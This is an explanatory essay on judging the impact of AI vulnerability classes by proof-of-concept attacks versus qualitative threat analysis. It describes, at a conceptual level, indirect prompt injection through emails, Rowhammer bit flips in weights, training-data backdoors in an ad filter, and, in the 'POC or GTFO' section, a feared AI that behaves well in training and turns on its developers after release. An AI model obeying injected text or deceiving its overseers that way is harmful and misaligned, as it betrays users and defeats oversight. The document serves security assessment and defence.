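# Proof-of-Concept Attacks and Qualitative Analysis in Assessing the Impact of Vulnerability Classes on AI Systems

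## The two methods and the question they answer

A proof-of-concept attack and a qualitative analysis are two ways of assessing how much harm a class of security weaknesses could do to an artificial intelligence (AI) system. To make a proof of concept, a team builds one working attack and runs it against one system. In a qualitative analysis, the team uses its knowledge of how AI systems work to reason about what an attacker could achieve with the whole class, without running an attack. Both methods help teams decide which weaknesses to fix first, what to report to a vendor, and whether a system is fit for release. They take different amounts of time and yield different kinds of evidence, and few teams have the resources to do both for every weakness they know of.

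### Terms

A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a particular system that someone could use to cause an outcome its owner wants to prevent. CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre that helps to coordinate the disclosure of software flaws, defines the term in *Vulnerability* as any conditions or behaviour that let someone break a security policy, even an unwritten one. The causes it lists include coding errors, design decisions, configuration, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives more than a dozen definitions in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, and several cover weaknesses that someone may trigger by accident as well as on purpose.

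Unwritten rules about what counts as a vulnerability cause trouble with AI, because it is hard to say where ordinary use ends and attack begins. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the report of a July 2022 workshop held by centres at Georgetown and Stanford, gives the example of a person who wears sunglasses in front of a facial recognition camera. The sunglasses make the system perform worse, as would a pattern that an attacker had computed for that purpose. Two analysts may therefore disagree about whether there is a vulnerability before they consider how severe it is.

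A *vulnerability class* is a set of vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Security catalogues call that cause a *weakness*. One of NIST's definitions of the term, taken from a public list of flaw types kept by the non-profit MITRE, is a condition in a component that could, in some circumstances, help to introduce vulnerabilities. A class therefore includes vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet, some of them in systems that nobody has built yet, so judging a class is different from judging a single bug.

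BSA, a trade association of software companies, defines an *exploit* as a program or sample code that makes a vulnerable system do something unintended. For an AI system, the "code" may be a paragraph of plain English. A *proof of concept* is a working demonstration that a specific attack succeeds against a specific system under stated conditions. These conditions are part of the result and include the model version, the attacker's access, and the number of attempts.

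*Qualitative analysis* is structured reasoning about what a vulnerability class would let an attacker do, without carrying out the attack. The word "qualitative" comes from risk assessment, where, according to NIST's *Measurements for Information Security*, a qualitative assessment sorts risks into non-numerical categories or levels, such as low, moderate and high. It does not mean informal. A proof of concept can also be non-numerical, since one successful attack establishes a fact about one system without measuring anything.

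*Impact* is the harm that follows if someone uses a vulnerability. *Likelihood* is how probable it is that someone will. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), as quoted in the glossary of the archival research project InterPARES Trust, treats risk as typically a function of the two. One can easily be high while the other is low. A flaw that would expose a company's whole customer database has a high impact even if only a handful of people could reach the flaw. Impact also varies widely, and CERT/CC's examples range from viewing someone's private data to bodily injury.

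These judgements all depend on a *threat model*, a statement of what the owner wants to protect, who may attack it and what access they have. NIST describes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence of some entity, which may be as small as a piece of data or as large as a whole environment. The things worth protecting are *assets*: training data, weights, inputs and outputs. *Attacker capability* is the degree to which an attacker can read, change, add to or withhold an asset. The same vulnerability class can have no impact if the attacker can only type questions into a chat window, but severe impact if the attacker can run programs on the same machine as the model, even when both are after the same asset.

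### The layers of an AI system

Musser and colleagues distinguish the AI model, meaning only the numbers that training produces, from the AI system, which also includes the sensors, preprocessing software, logical rules and hardware around the model. Understanding most of what can go wrong requires looking at the whole system.

It helps to think of the system in layers:

- The data are the examples that a developer trains the model on, and the documents or records that it draws on once it is running.
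- The model is its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output.
- The application is the code that assembles the input, passes it to the model and acts on what comes back, often through plugins that reach other systems.
- The supporting software includes the machine-learning libraries and the run-time environment that lets the model use its hardware.
- The hardware is the memory and the processors, usually graphics processors (GPUs).

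*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, uses nearly the same division. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, also separates a model's training environment from the operating environment that follows, and notes that data from operation may be used in further training. An attacker's input to a running system can therefore affect the model's later weights.

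An attacker can change what a model does without altering the model itself. For example, before an image reaches a classifier, a software library rescales its pixel values to the range used in training. An attacker who inserts malicious code into that library through a conventional intrusion can skew the values slightly and change the classifier's answers. The weights remain exactly as the developer left them, so a check of the model file will find nothing wrong. Smith and Ingram describe this route and several like it, including a compromised library that adds noise to images or cuts text short. They also point to the step in which developers reduce the precision of a model's numbers so that it fits on a cheaper device. Researchers have shown that an attacker can use this conversion to trigger bad behaviour.

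Such footholds exist outside the laboratory too. Smith and Ingram report that in late 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package to the public index of Python software. It had the same name as a component that test versions of the PyTorch machine-learning library depended on, and the installer installed it instead of the real component. The package stole user names and system files. Their account mentions no tampering with models, but code in that position could have altered them.

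According to Smith and Ingram, AI changes what an intruder may want. Intruders traditionally aimed to gain privileges, move through a network and steal data. They may now prefer to slow a system down, flood its operators with false alarms or quietly lower its accuracy. A National Academies committee, writing about how to test AI for the US Air Force, judged that the most likely risks to such systems come through this kind of ordinary cyber access to the data, model, software or output. Kiribuchi and colleagues instead assume that ordinary defences are in place and cover only attacks specific to AI. Both scopes are defensible, but they would give a security team rather different lists of vulnerability classes to consider.

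### Two classes: bit flips and prompt injection

A *bit flip* is an unintended change of one stored binary digit, from 0 to 1 or back. Some happen by accident, but an attacker can cause others with Rowhammer. In this technique, as Kiribuchi and colleagues explain, a program accesses certain rows of a memory chip so often that electrical interference disturbs the rows next to them. If those rows hold a model's weights, the damage depends on which bit flips. A 16-bit floating-point number, a common format for weights, works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, five give the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and ten give the fraction, which fills in the detail. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes a weight of 0.5 to about 0.5005, which hardly matters. But the top bit of the exponent stands for 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by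 2<sup>16</sup>, and 0.5 becomes 32,768. The network multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results, so one term of that size can outweigh all the others. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced flips of this kind on a GPU and sharply cut the accuracy of image classifiers.

*Prompt injection*, which requires no access to memory, places instructions in text that a model reads so that the model follows them instead of its user's or operator's. This can work because a language model receives its operator's rules, its user's request and any documents as one run of text, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions to follow from material to work on. Kiribuchi and colleagues call the attack direct when the attacker types the instructions in as a user, and indirect when the instructions are in an outside source that the system consults. For instance, an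 assistant that summarises a person's email may read a stranger's message containing instructions to do something else. The harm depends largely on what the application lets the model do. Smith and Ingram note that a malicious request can lead to database commands if the system is connected to a database, and to running code if it has a terminal. Kiribuchi and colleagues link prompt injection to many impacts, including leaked data, corrupted records, bypassed safeguards and the compromise of the whole system, while they list two for Rowhammer, a malfunctioning model and a leaked model.

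*Data poisoning* means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants, sometimes only when a trigger is present. In an experiment that Smith and Ingram cite, a small yellow square on a stop sign made a poisoned model classify the sign as a speed-limit sign.

### Why impact is hard to judge

With conventional software, an attack that works once will often work again on the same version. A language model usually draws each next word at random from a weighted set of candidates, so the same injected text can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Testers therefore report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that succeed in a defined test. An attack with a low success rate is easy to miss but can still matter. Suppose an injected instruction has an independent one in a hundred chance of working on each try. A tester who tries it ten times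 has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who sends it to a thousand inboxes is almost certain to succeed at least once. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, calls for evaluation methods that reflect this randomness. The randomness also complicates the work of analysts, who have to rate a class of vulnerabilities that can be exploited only some of the time.

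Two deployments of the same model may also differ in ways that decide the outcome. Some organisations retrain continuously on new data, and others fine-tune (train further on their own examples) a separate version for each group of devices. Musser and colleagues warn that in both cases attacks and defences may not carry over from one version to another. *Securing AI*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre that co-hosted their workshop, similarly says that machine-learning systems are more likely than traditional software to be unique to their users. This is a problem of *external validity*, how far a result obtained in one setting holds in others, and it affects qualitative analysis as well as demonstrations. An analyst who gives prompt injection a single rating gives the same rating to a museum's visitor guide that can only talk and a bank's assistant that can move money.

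Conventional vulnerabilities often end when the vendor issues a patch and customers install it. Alhajjar and colleagues find that many AI vulnerabilities are only partially patchable, because they arise from the data, the architecture or the training objective, and that they can persist from one version of a model to the next. Retraining may help, but Musser and colleagues caution that it can be expensive, may lower performance on ordinary inputs and is sometimes not feasible. They expect owners to keep systems with known vulnerabilities online behind some protective measure. The impact of such a vulnerability then depends on how well and how long that measure holds, which is much harder to estimate than the flaw's initial effect. This applies far more to prompt injection than to bit flips, because an operator can undo a flipped weight by reloading the model from a clean copy, although the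 memory chip that allowed the flip is still there.

### Three months, one attack or twenty classes

Suppose a company is about to connect a language-model assistant, running on GPUs rented from a cloud provider, to its customers' email and its own records. Its security team has three months before launch and a list of twenty vulnerability classes that might apply, including prompt injection, data poisoning and bit flips. A list that long is realistic, since Alhajjar and colleagues count 31 classes in generative AI systems.

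The team could spend the three months on one class and build a working attack against a copy of the company's own system. If the attack succeeds, the team can show the managers exactly what happened, under which conditions and how often, but it will have learned little about the other nineteen classes. If the attack fails, the team may be unable to tell the managers whether the system is safe or the attack needed more time.

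It could instead analyse all twenty classes. Three months is about 65 working days, so each class would get a little over three days. This would produce twenty ratings, each supported by an argument about assets, access and consequences, without anyone trying any of the attacks. A manager who doubted a rating could dispute the argument but would have no test result to examine.

The team has to commit itself before it knows which of the twenty classes would hurt the company most.

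## What a demonstration can prove and what needs an argument

The two ways of spending the three months would leave the managers with statements of different logical form:

- A proof of concept establishes that some attack works on some system under some conditions.
- The conclusion of a class-level analysis is that on every system with a certain property, some attack gives the attacker a certain capability.

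One success is enough to prove that an attack is possible. If the team gets the email assistant to forward a customer's record even once, nobody can claim the attack is impossible, though people may still argue about how much it matters.

The second covers systems that nobody has examined. For prompt injection, the property might be that the model receives instructions and outside documents as one run of text, and the capability might be control over whatever the application lets the model do. Successful attacks cannot prove this, however many there are, because the next system may be an exception. Observation cannot refute it either, because a counterexample would have to be a system that has the property and resists every attack, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

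### Herley's asymmetry

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016) argues that people can observe that a thing is insecure by watching it fail, but can never observe that it is secure, because security concerns the future. For example, the claim that someone will guess a certain password has no deadline. A correct guess proves it, but no period without one disproves it, since the guess may still come. Herley used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not show that the password is secure. The argument requires no particular definition of security, only that people recognise a bad outcome when one occurs.

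A defence is *sufficient* if every system that has it is secure, so one successful attack on a system with the defence refutes a claim that it is sufficient. A defence is *necessary* if every system that lacks it is insecure. No observation can refute a claim that a defence is necessary, because that would require observing that a system without it is secure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure.

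Some memory chips store extra bits that let the hardware detect and correct a flipped bit. If an engineer claims that such memory is enough to protect a model's weights, an attacker can disprove the claim by altering the weights on a machine that uses it. But if the engineer claims that weights are never safe without this memory, a cloud provider could run ordinary memory for ten years without finding an altered weight and still not disprove the claim, because an attack could come later.

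The claim that every system with a certain property is vulnerable means the same as the claim that a system must lack that property to be secure. The strongest form of class-level analysis is therefore a claim of necessity, like the engineer's second claim, and experience will not correct it if it is wrong.

Herley draws two practical consequences. First, defences accumulate, because a newly observed or merely imagined attack can justify adding a measure, but no event can justify removing one. Second, people easily mistake sufficient measures for necessary ones, because the same evidence fits both claims. For example, using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from spreading to another. But treating this as necessary for a hundred accounts with random 40-bit passwords means asking a person to remember 4,525 random bits, which Herley compares to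 memorising the first 1,362 places of π.

Second, nobody can rank such measures by evidence. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who disagreed greatly about which advice to ordinary users mattered most. The company's team would face the same problem with its twenty vulnerability classes. If every analysis ended in "you must fix this", the managers could choose among them only by deciding whose assumptions sounded most plausible.

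### What can happen and what will

Some security writers avoid predictions by calling a system insecure if a bad outcome *can* happen, whether or not it ever will. Herley quotes a popular textbook that merges what can happen with what will, asserting that attackers "can (and will) use any means they can". The usual justification is that many computer exploits require almost no resources. But few people believe that everything that can happen does. An attacker who can easily guess a password has little reason to watch its owner type it.

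Weakening "a bad outcome will occur" to "a bad outcome can occur" does not justify the claim that a security measure is necessary. A system on which bad outcomes cannot happen is secure, but nobody can observe that something cannot happen. The warning "if you don't do X, a bad outcome can occur" is close to empty, since the listener learns only that X does not rule out whatever X does not rule out.

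A proof of concept shows that a particular attack is possible, but not whether anyone will use it. For example, a laboratory attack that corrupts a model through bit flips shows that someone with the right access can do it. Whether criminals will do the same depends on the effort and expense involved and on their alternatives, such as tricking an administrator out of a password, which may be easier. The team therefore learns something about impact from the demonstration, but much less about likelihood.

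Herley makes a related point about the assumptions behind security proofs that also applies to threat models. If an analyst underestimates what attackers can do, a successful attack will expose the mistake, but nothing will expose an overestimate. Suppose the team assumes that a hostile customer of the cloud provider can run programs on the same GPU as the assistant. If the provider's scheduling makes this impossible, the team may pay for protection against it indefinitely and take the absence of attacks as a sign that the protection works.

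### Making a class-level claim refutable

Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, report that security researchers make surprisingly little use of practices on which other sciences agree, such as keeping deduction separate from observation. Deduction draws out what its assumptions already contain, so its conclusions about the world are no more certain than those assumptions. Much analysis of vulnerability classes is deductive. For example, if a model cannot reliably tell instructions from documents, then anyone who can get text into its input can try to steer it. That inference is sound, but how often such attempts succeed against a given product has to be learned by observing the product.

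Assumptions also need to be tested by measurement, even when they look reasonable. Herley and van Oorschot borrow an example from the economist Milton Friedman, that assuming no air resistance works for a falling brick but not for a feather, and only measurement shows which case applies. They also warn that the vaguer a claim is, the easier it is to confirm and the harder to refute. Every Scotsman who eats his porridge without sugar confirms the claim that "no true Scotsman" sweetens it, but one who adds sugar doesn't refute it, because he can be dismissed as not a true Scotsman. The phrase "a sufficiently motivated attacker", which Herley singles out, has the same problem, because any failed attack can be explained by saying that the attacker was not motivated enough.

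Refutability is not a perfect test. Herley and van Oorschot concede that people may disagree about whether an observation refutes a claim. Karl Popper, the philosopher who proposed the test, denied that the theory of natural selection was testable, then changed his mind. The test is still useful to a security team. In the 2017 IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley advises managers to describe the evidence that would convince them they were wrong.

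Consider the sentence "This class endangers every AI agent", where an agent is a system in which a model takes actions as well as producing text. No evidence could count against it. "Endangers" may mean "can harm" or "will harm". The sentence names no attacker, and an agent with a clean record may simply have been lucky so far. The team could replace it with this:

> An outsider who can only send email to a customer will get the launch version of our assistant to forward a planted customer record to an outside address within ten working days of testing.

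This claim specifies a system, a kind of access, an outcome and a period. It is false if the planted record has not leaked after ten days of testing. Planting a record matters because Herley's argument assumes that people recognise a bad outcome, and a leak of real data might go unnoticed.

The new sentence covers only one assistant, so it lacks the breadth that made class-level analysis attractive. The team can recover some of that breadth by predicting results across a sample. It might claim that an outsider, given ten working days per assistant, will succeed against at least eight of ten assistants drawn at random from those that read outside email and can send their own. This is still a claim about a class, and three failures would refute it.

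Claims about defences need the same correction. If filtered and unfiltered accounts fare equally well, supporters of the claim "filtering incoming mail improves security" can still explain the result away. A defence may matter only in some circumstances. Herley gives the example of lifeboats, which make no difference to the passengers unless the ship sinks. An attack may also be too rare for the comparison to detect anything. Herley estimates that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, testing any countermeasure would probably take millions of users and several years. The claim therefore needs to state when the filter should make a difference. For example, the team could predict that assistants behind the filter will obey fewer injected messages than assistants without it when testers send both groups the same set. Equal results would then count against the filter, at least for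 those messages.

### What a failed attack shows

If the ten days pass and the planted record stays where it is, the team has refuted its own prediction but has not shown that the assistant is secure. There may still be an attack that the testers lacked the skill, time or luck to find. Böhme (2024) explains in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* that testing examines only some of a program's possible runs, while security is a claim about all of them. His example is Suricata, an open-source program that detects network intrusions. Its developers fuzzed it for years, using a machine to feed it huge numbers of unusual inputs. The fuzzing missed a one-line division-by-zero error that an attacker could have used to disable the program, and a person later found it by reading the code carefully.

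A failed attack does give some information about how much effort success would take. If skilled testers with full access to the design fail after ten days of trying, an outsider of similar skill will probably need longer. How far repeated failures should lower an estimate is a statistical question, and the answer depends on how closely the tests resemble what attackers would do.

Class-level analysis can miss things too. Marcel Böhme of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy observes that analysts always reason about a simplified model of a system. An attacker can break the real system even when everything the analysts established about the model is true. His most striking example is the seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system. Its developers wrote 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of mathematical proof, which showed, among other things, that programs could not read information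 they were not entitled to. The Spectre attack, which infers secrets from small differences in how long a processor takes to do its work, appeared four years later. The proof did not cover timing, so Spectre could leak data without contradicting it. Three days of structured reasoning can leave similar gaps. Attacks that flip bits in memory exploit one such gap, since someone who studies only the software will assume that memory returns what the program stored there.

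Böhme calls an analysis *over-approximate* if it includes behaviour the system cannot produce, so that it reports flaws that do not exist, and *under-approximate* if it leaves out behaviour the system can produce, so that it misses real flaws. He uses the terms for automated tools, but they also suit the two methods here. Reasoning about a whole class tends towards over-approximation and building attacks one at a time tends towards under-approximation, though seL4 shows that this is not always the case.

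His remedy is a cycle in which researchers look for evidence that a system is insecure despite its protection, repair both the system and the method that failed to catch the flaw, and then search again. The company's team can likewise use demonstrations to test its analysis. If an injection succeeds against a class it had rated "low", the team should fix the assistant, but it should also find the assumption behind the rating and correct it wherever else it was used.

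Böhme's own starting point does not meet Herley's standard. He holds that people must assume any "sufficiently large" software system has exploitable flaws. No observation could refute that, because nobody can confirm by observation that a system is flawless, and because "sufficiently large" can be redefined to exclude any counterexample. The claim works better as a rule of caution than as a finding. The cycle still makes sense under such a rule, although some searches will find nothing.

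### The dispute over "POC or GTFO"

Hackers respond to untested claims with "POC or GTFO", meaning that someone who reports a flaw should produce a proof of concept or get out. Some bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reports of flaws, also require a proof of concept. In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, the pseudonymous writer lc (2023) recommended the rule to readers of LessWrong, a forum with many members who worry about advanced AI. In the title, "||" means "or", "alignment" is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and "wordcelism" is slang for relying too heavily on verbal argument.

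Part of the case is that researchers have an incentive to list everything that could go wrong and claim credit for whatever does. People remember correct warnings and forget mistaken ones, because nobody notices when a large company is not attacked. Warnings also raise demand for security researchers, and the field attracts people who already believe that security is poor.

The other part concerns knowledge. lc thinks it is too easy to invent an attack that a competent engineer will find convincing. Beginners keep finding that their attacks "almost" work, because the defenders anticipated them. Chess players call it "seeing ghosts" when someone fears threats that are not there because they cannot analyse the position properly. Such a player defends the wrong squares, and lc believes that security teams do the same.

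An invented dialogue set in the 1980s illustrates this. At a party, a man warns the developer of fingerd, a small network program that gave out information about a computer's users, that the programming language C makes it easy to corrupt a program's memory. Asked what an attack would look like, the man guesses that an overlong message could overwrite the program's own instructions. They agree to make that region of memory read-only. Years later most of the internet goes down. The danger was real, but the attack they had pictured was normally impossible, so their defence gave no protection.

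In the second version, the developer insists on a proof of concept. The man spends eight weeks on it, finds that his first idea was wrong, and returns with an attack that works on a sample program. The attack puts the attacker's instructions in an area of memory meant for data and makes the program run them. The two then choose a defence that would stop this attack by forbidding the machine to run anything stored in that area.

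The story supports lc's point about ghosts, but because it is invented, it is not evidence of how often they occur. It also supports the other side more than lc acknowledges. The internet goes down in the second version too, because a cleverer attacker reuses instructions already in the program. As lc notes, the lasting remedy would have been to change the language or its tools so that memory corruption could not happen. That remedy addresses the whole class, which the man at the party had named correctly in his first sentence. He was wrong about the details of the attack. The proof of concept corrected those details, and then drew both men's attention to a defence against one variant.

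One reader objected that the poor answer took five minutes at a party and the better one took eight weeks, so the comparison might show only that more effort gives a better answer. The reply was that most of the eight weeks would be spent discovering that one had misunderstood the problem. The same reader argued that a list limited to fully worked-out exploits will leave out real threats, though a list of speculations will include false alarms. In a complicated system, it can be very hard to find a vulnerability and just as hard to show that there is none, so the owner has to plan for threats that are likely but unproven.

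In 2023 lc's post used Rowhammer, a technique for causing bit flips, as an example of a ghost, a find that usually fails in practice because engineers at cloud providers have chosen small technical details that defeat it. Two years later, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on a GPU. This does not refute the post, which was about well-defended commercial systems. But a team that had waited for a demonstration on a GPU would have left the whole class off its list until 2025.

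Toy demonstrations of future risks are easy to build but may have little to do with the real danger, while realistic ones could be dangerous in themselves. One commenter, who did not want anyone to build a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence, suggested softening the rule to "POC || admit you're unsure". Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, described experiments on *goal misgeneralisation* as weak proofs of concept. In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns a goal that fits its training but pursues the wrong thing elsewhere. The feared system would behave well throughout training and turn on its developers after release, because it had reasoned that this would serve its ends. The models in the experiments did no such reasoning, and more varied training data would have fixed them. In the comments on *POC || GTFO culture*, its author ranks demonstrations by realism,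 with failures in real consumer products first, then failures that researchers create with standard machine-learning tools, and last those that need deliberately strange conditions to imitate abilities that models do not yet have.

Another objection was that few people could produce a meaningful demonstration. Soon after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, a commenter guessed that perhaps a thousand people in the world, or ten thousand, had the necessary models, data and computers. The reply was that researchers could build examples with public tools, just as the man at the party wrote a sample program when he did not have fingerd's code. The objection is stronger for some vulnerability classes than for others. Anyone with an account can attempt prompt injection on a public chatbot, but an attack on the weights of a commercial model needs access that few outsiders have.

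A later LessWrong discussion settled part of the dispute by distinguishing two kinds of claim. It is fair to ask for a demonstration when someone claims that a program has a particular flaw, but a sceptic can doubt that a program is almost certainly free of serious flaws without exhibiting one, because so many confident developers have turned out to be wrong. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has for example announced fixes for bugs that showed signs of memory corruption without waiting for working attacks, presuming that with enough effort someone could exploit at least some of them. As one participant in the discussion observed, Mozilla can do this because researchers have already turned tens of thousands of similar bugs into serious attacks.

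Another participant pointed to cryptographers, who by 2006 were holding a conference on codes that could withstand quantum computers, although the best demonstration so far had used a quantum computer to factor 15 into 3 and 5. A mathematical result showed that a large enough quantum computer would break the codes in common use, and the only open assumption was that someone would build one. Both cases suggest that a team can reasonably act on an undemonstrated member of a class when many other members have been successfully attacked, or when the argument rests on a few assumptions that the team can state and monitor. Prompt injection meets the first condition far better than most AI vulnerability classes do.

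Each method can raise a false alarm (a *false positive*), miss a real danger (a *false negative*) or lead to the wrong defence:

| Error | Proof of concept | Qualitative analysis |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | The attack works on a test copy, or with access that real outsiders lack, and the team assumes that it threatens the live system. | The attack sounds plausible, but a detail of the real system blocks it. |
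| False negative | The testers run out of time, skill or luck, or never try that class. | The harmful route lies outside the analyst's description of the system, as timing did for seL4. |
| Wrong defence | The team blocks the variant it saw and leaves the underlying cause in place. | The team blocks an attack that it imagined and leaves the real one open. |

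## How analysts assess a whole class without attacking

An analyst who rates a vulnerability class without attacking anything must show, in steps others can check, how the weakness leads to harm. In most published methods, the analyst divides the AI system into parts and considers what an attacker could do to each. Many start with a known attack, and the analyst looks for a way to carry it out on one product. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), from Intel, presents a method that starts with the assets instead. For each vulnerability known to the security team, whether an ordinary software flaw or one specific to AI, the analyst records which assets it affects and how much control or visibility it would give an attacker. The analyst considers which attacks this makes possible only after recording it.

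### Eight types of asset, nine capabilities

The method sorts the assets of an AI system into eight types:

- Inputs include the user's request, earlier conversation, retrieved documents, and the descriptions and results of any tools the model can use.
- Outputs are the generated text, error messages and requests that the model sends to tools.
- Output details are extras such as confidence scores and explanations, which some attacks need.
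- Datasets serve for training, for validation or as a store of documents to consult.
- Model parameters are the weights, the intermediate values that the model computes as it runs, and the updates that change the weights during training.
- Hyperparameters are settings such as the model's architecture and how fast it learns.
- Validation or monitoring criteria are the tests and thresholds that developers apply to the model.
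- Validation or monitoring results are the findings of those tests, which can show an attacker where the model is weak.

Security practitioners traditionally describe damage to an asset as a loss of confidentiality (someone reads it), integrity (someone changes it) or availability (its owner cannot use it). Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide these into nine capabilities, with four each for confidentiality and integrity and one for availability.

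| Capability | What the attacker can do to the asset | Weaker capabilities it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read all of it | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect |
| Partially inspect | Read part of it | Indirectly inspect |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer its properties from how the system behaves | None |
| Monitor | See whether and how often the system uses it | None |
| Make arbitrary changes | Change any part of it freely | All the others except monitor (withholding by deletion) |
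| Make limited changes | Change part of it, or change it only within constraints such as staying unnoticed | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect, influence, contribute |
| Influence | Affect it indirectly, usually through a related asset | Indirectly inspect |
| Contribute | Add to it without being able to read it | Influence and indirectly inspect, for the attacker's own data only |
| Withhold | Keep others from using it | None |

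The older vocabulary has no good word for *contribute*, which the Intel researchers consider especially common and damaging in AI. For example, a stranger who emails an AI assistant's user adds to the model's input without seeing the rest of it, and one who publishes a web page may be adding to the next training set. The term "loss of integrity" doesn't distinguish these cases from that of an intruder who can rewrite the whole dataset.

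The right-hand column helps prevent analysts from overlooking attacks. Suppose an engineer records that a flaw lets an attacker make limited changes to a dataset. If an attack requires only the ability to contribute to the dataset, the table shows the analyst that this attack is possible too. The implications are deliberately generous. For example, the table lists full read access as implied by the ability to make arbitrary changes, even though a program that can overwrite a region of memory cannot always read it. The analyst can then strike out a capability that does not apply, which is easier than thinking of every capability that might.

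For attacks, the analyst instead records the least capability an attacker would need. An attacker with more than that can still carry out the attack, though perhaps by a different technique.

### How capabilities weaken as they spread

Control over one component usually gives weaker control over the whole asset. For example, a model may read short descriptions of the tools available to it. An attacker who controls one description can make arbitrary changes to it but cannot read or alter the user's request in the same input, and so can only contribute to the input as a whole. Similarly, an attacker may control one of two sources for a dataset. If people check that source by hand when they label it, the attacker can make only limited changes to it, has no access to the other source, and so can only contribute to the combined dataset.

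An attacker's capabilities also weaken as they pass from one asset to another that depends on it. Someone who can make arbitrary changes to the training data gains only *influence* over the model, because the training algorithm sets the weights. Likewise, an attacker who writes the whole input only influences the output. If one model's output becomes another's input, this influence extends to the second model.

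The scale measures an attacker's control, not the resulting harm. Contributing to an input is among the weakest forms of writing, but it suffices for prompt injection, and influencing the output of a bank's assistant may be enough to move money. An analyst who treated the scale as a ranking of impact would therefore underrate prompt injection as a class.

An attacker can sometimes turn a weak capability into a strong one, so analysts have to look for these conversions as well as for vulnerabilities. In one example from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, an attacker times a model as it runs, which is a form of indirect inspection. By comparing these timings with those expected of known designs, the attacker may work out the model's architecture and so inspect an asset that nobody meant to reveal. Programmers can prevent this by making the code take the same time whatever it computes, so that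 the timings carry no information.

A vulnerability's impact also depends on the stage of the system's life. A deployed program normally reads the weights without writing them back, so a change an attacker makes to them while the model is running does not reach the stored copy. The training data are usually not on the deployed machine, but the model has memorised some of them, and an attacker can learn about them by studying its answers.

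### A backdoor in an advertisement filter

The first phase of the method produces an *adversary footprint*, a list of every capability that an attacker could gain over each asset at each stage from data collection to deployment. Some entries come from vulnerabilities in the team's own systems. Others are assumptions about components that the team obtained elsewhere, such as a pre-trained model whose maker keeps the training process secret. In the second phase, the analyst breaks known attacks down into the capabilities that they require and compares these requirements with the footprint. If *F* is the footprint and *R(t)* the set of requirements of attack *t*, the attack is in scope when

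> for every *r* in *R(t)* there is some *c* in *F* that covers *r*,

where a capability covers a requirement if it applies to the same asset and either matches what the attack needs or implies it.

The paper's main example is an image classifier that keeps unacceptable advertisements off a website. The attacker wants to install a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes the classifier approve any image containing a certain trigger pattern. The pattern may be noise too faint for people to see.

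The attacker could get the trigger into the training data in several ways. Publishing a doctored dataset that the victim then uses would count as making limited changes, because the alterations have to escape notice. Breaking into the victim's data store would give the same capability. A compromised software library could add the trigger just before each image enters training. These changes could be arbitrary, because hardly anyone stores or reviews the images at that point. The attacker could also submit harmless-looking images to a system that collects new training data. This needs no break-in or access to anyone else's data, so the minimum requirement for the training set is *contribute*.

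A backdoor is useless unless the attacker can also make limited changes to the classifier's inputs, enough to show it an image containing the trigger. An attacker who cannot afford the advertising space, for example, fails this second requirement. If both requirements are met, the attacker can influence the classifier's output, but only for images with the trigger and only towards the classification the attacker planned.

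Suppose the website retrains its filter every month on advertisements its reviewers have accepted. Any advertiser can then add to the training data and also alter the advertisements it submits later. The analyst can therefore establish that the attack is in scope without poisoning any images. The website could stop retraining on advertisers' images, or it could have a second, independently trained model check the filter's decisions, which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest as an alternative to costly retraining.

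The analyst still does not know how many poisoned images the attack would need, or how many of them reviewers would spot. The entry "contribute to the training dataset" is the same whatever those numbers are, yet an advertiser might be able to afford fifty images and not half a million.

The comparison can also mislead if the footprint pools everyone's capabilities. A team might combine an employee's access to the training data with a stranger's ability to submit images, and report an attack that neither could perform alone. The Intel researchers advise teams to note which adversary would gain each capability. The team then has to compare each adversary's capabilities separately, unless it thinks the adversaries might cooperate.

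### A hardware fault in the same terms

The method's main practical advantage is that people with different specialisms can split the work. In a second example, a hardware expert studies *fault injection*, an attack that disturbs a device so that it makes an error. Rowhammer, which causes bit flips, is one such attack. The expert does not need to know anything about attacks on AI and only has to record that the fault would allow "transient writes to model weights, during inference" (while the trained model is in use).

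The expert, or a colleague who knows AI but not memory chips, can look up this entry in a shared table of attacks to see what it enables. The paper names an evasion attack, in which the attacker gets the model to give a wrong answer. Both can use the term "transient", which means that reloading the model would undo the damage.

Analysts still need judgement to choose the right capability. The paper's definitions list fault injection as one way to gain *influence*, which seems right for an attacker who can disturb the memory but not choose the result. An attacker who could choose exactly which bit to flip would be closer to making limited changes. According to the table of implications, that attacker could also partially inspect the weights, but flipping a bit doesn't necessarily reveal anything, so the analyst might reasonably reject that implication.

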